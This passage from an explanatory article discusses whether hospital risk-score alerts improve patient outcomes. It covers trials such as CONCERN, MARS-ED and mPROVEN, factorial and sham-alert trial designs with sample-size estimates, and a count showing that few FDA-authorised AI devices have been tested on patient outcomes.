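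The explanation fits MARS-ED and the cardiology display well, since staff there had a forecast and no instructions, and it also fits the MRI trial. But in two of the largest randomised trials in which fewer patients died, CONCERN and the ECG alert, the response was left entirely to staff. The alerts to stop drugs did name an action, and doctors took it more often, but patients did not clearly benefit.

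An older trial found no clear benefit from sending warnings directly to people who could respond. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Marin Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent warnings about patients on eight wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, in St Louis, to the rapid response team. Among 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose warnings reached the team went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose warnings were hidden. RWJBarnabas reported fewer deaths with a similar arrangement. The older trial was small enough to miss a moderate benefit, and the newer study wasn't randomised, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

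Specifying a response affects how much staff do differently, but it can't make the response work. In the MRI trial, both parts of Zhou's formula were probably large, because most women who are offered a scan can have one and MRI finds cancers that mammograms miss. For the blood pressure drugs, the alert changed what doctors did, but the change seems to have had no benefit for patients. A vague warning can still help if staff know something useful to do, as doctors may have when CONCERN drew their attention to a patient.

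A larger table of this kind still couldn't settle the matter. CONCERN and the cardiology display both left the response to staff, but they used different data, in different hospitals, with different patients, and the cardiology trial lost track of patients who moved beds. Any of these differences could explain why only one reduced deaths. Every other pair of trials in the table also differs in ways that could affect the results.

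Sorting the systems is also partly a matter of opinion. The first kidney alert came with ready-made orders, so someone could say it specified a response, and moving it to the top row would make the explanation look weaker. Someone who already knows the results can easily describe the successful systems as having a clear response and the failures as lacking one.

### Trials that could answer the question

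To find out whether a specified response matters, researchers need to vary it within one trial, among similar patients in the same hospitals. The simplest design compares usual care, the score alone, and the score with the specified response.

mPROVEN, an American trial about opioid overdoses, is built this way. Some primary care clinicians provide usual care. Others see a flag in the records of patients whom a model considers to be at elevated risk of an overdose, and a third group sees the flag along with "nudges", prompts in the record that steer clinicians towards safer care. A comparison of the first two groups gives the effect of the flag, and a comparison of the last two gives the effect of adding the nudges. Clinicians can still ignore a nudge, so the trial tests a stronger suggestion, which is less than a required response.

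A three-group trial can't rule out that the response would have worked just as well without the score. That requires a fourth group, in which staff give the same response to patients they themselves are worried about. Suppose such a trial found these deaths per 1,000 patients (the numbers are made up).

| | No score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual response | 40 | 38 |
| Specified response | 35 | 28 |

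The score prevents 2 deaths with the usual response and 7 with the specified response, so the specified response makes the score more useful. A trial without the bottom-left group, which gets the specified response but no score, would show only that deaths fell from 40 to 38 with the score and to 28 with both the score and the specified response. If that group had 28 deaths instead of 35, the score would add nothing once staff followed the specified response, and the hospital would not need the model.

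Trials like this have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 4.3% to 3.6%, the difference in the ECG trial, researchers would need about 12,000 patients in each group. Four groups would require nearly 50,000 patients, and more if researchers assigned whole wards to each group, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. Detecting that the score helps more when paired with one response than with another would require even more patients.

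Measuring treatment decisions as well as outcomes can make some large trials unnecessary. MARS-ED needed only 644 patients to show that the score hardly changed treatment plans, and a hospital that learned this in a pilot would have little reason to count deaths in a larger trial. When decisions do change, as they did with the kidney alerts, researchers still need to measure outcomes to learn whether the change helped.

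Another useful trial group would get sham alerts, which flag patients picked at random. Any message that makes a doctor look at a patient again might help. If the randomly picked patients did almost as well as patients picked by a model, the benefit would come mostly from the extra attention. Researchers would have to make sure that doctors didn't neglect other patients in the meantime. EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes* describes a 2026 review in which AI systems for heart care reduced deaths by 16% overall, but many of the trials had no sham version.

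Hospitals that plan to adopt a score anyway can at least randomise when each ward starts using it. In this stepped-wedge design, every group has the alert by the end. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes such a trial in South Korea. The trial would be a stronger test of cardiac arrest warnings than the two earlier Korean studies, though it compares only having the alert with not having it.

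### How rarely anyone checks

Most medical AI products reach patients without any test of their effect on patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts the devices using AI or machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025 and looks for trials of each one.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
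| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

The count includes every kind of authorised AI device, not just risk scores, and a device that only measures something on a scan may not need a trial that measures deaths. The count could also miss studies that weren't registered in advance or didn't name the product. But the FDA's list leaves out software that hospitals develop for their own use, and nobody has a similar count for such software.

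The review attributes the scarcity of trials more to money and regulation than to a lack of interest. A company can often get clearance by showing that its device resembles one already on the market, so it has little reason to pay for a trial that might find no benefit. Trials across several hospitals are also hard to organise. Other countries often rely on the FDA's decision, so poorer countries with very different patients and hospitals may use a device that nobody has tested on outcomes in the United States.
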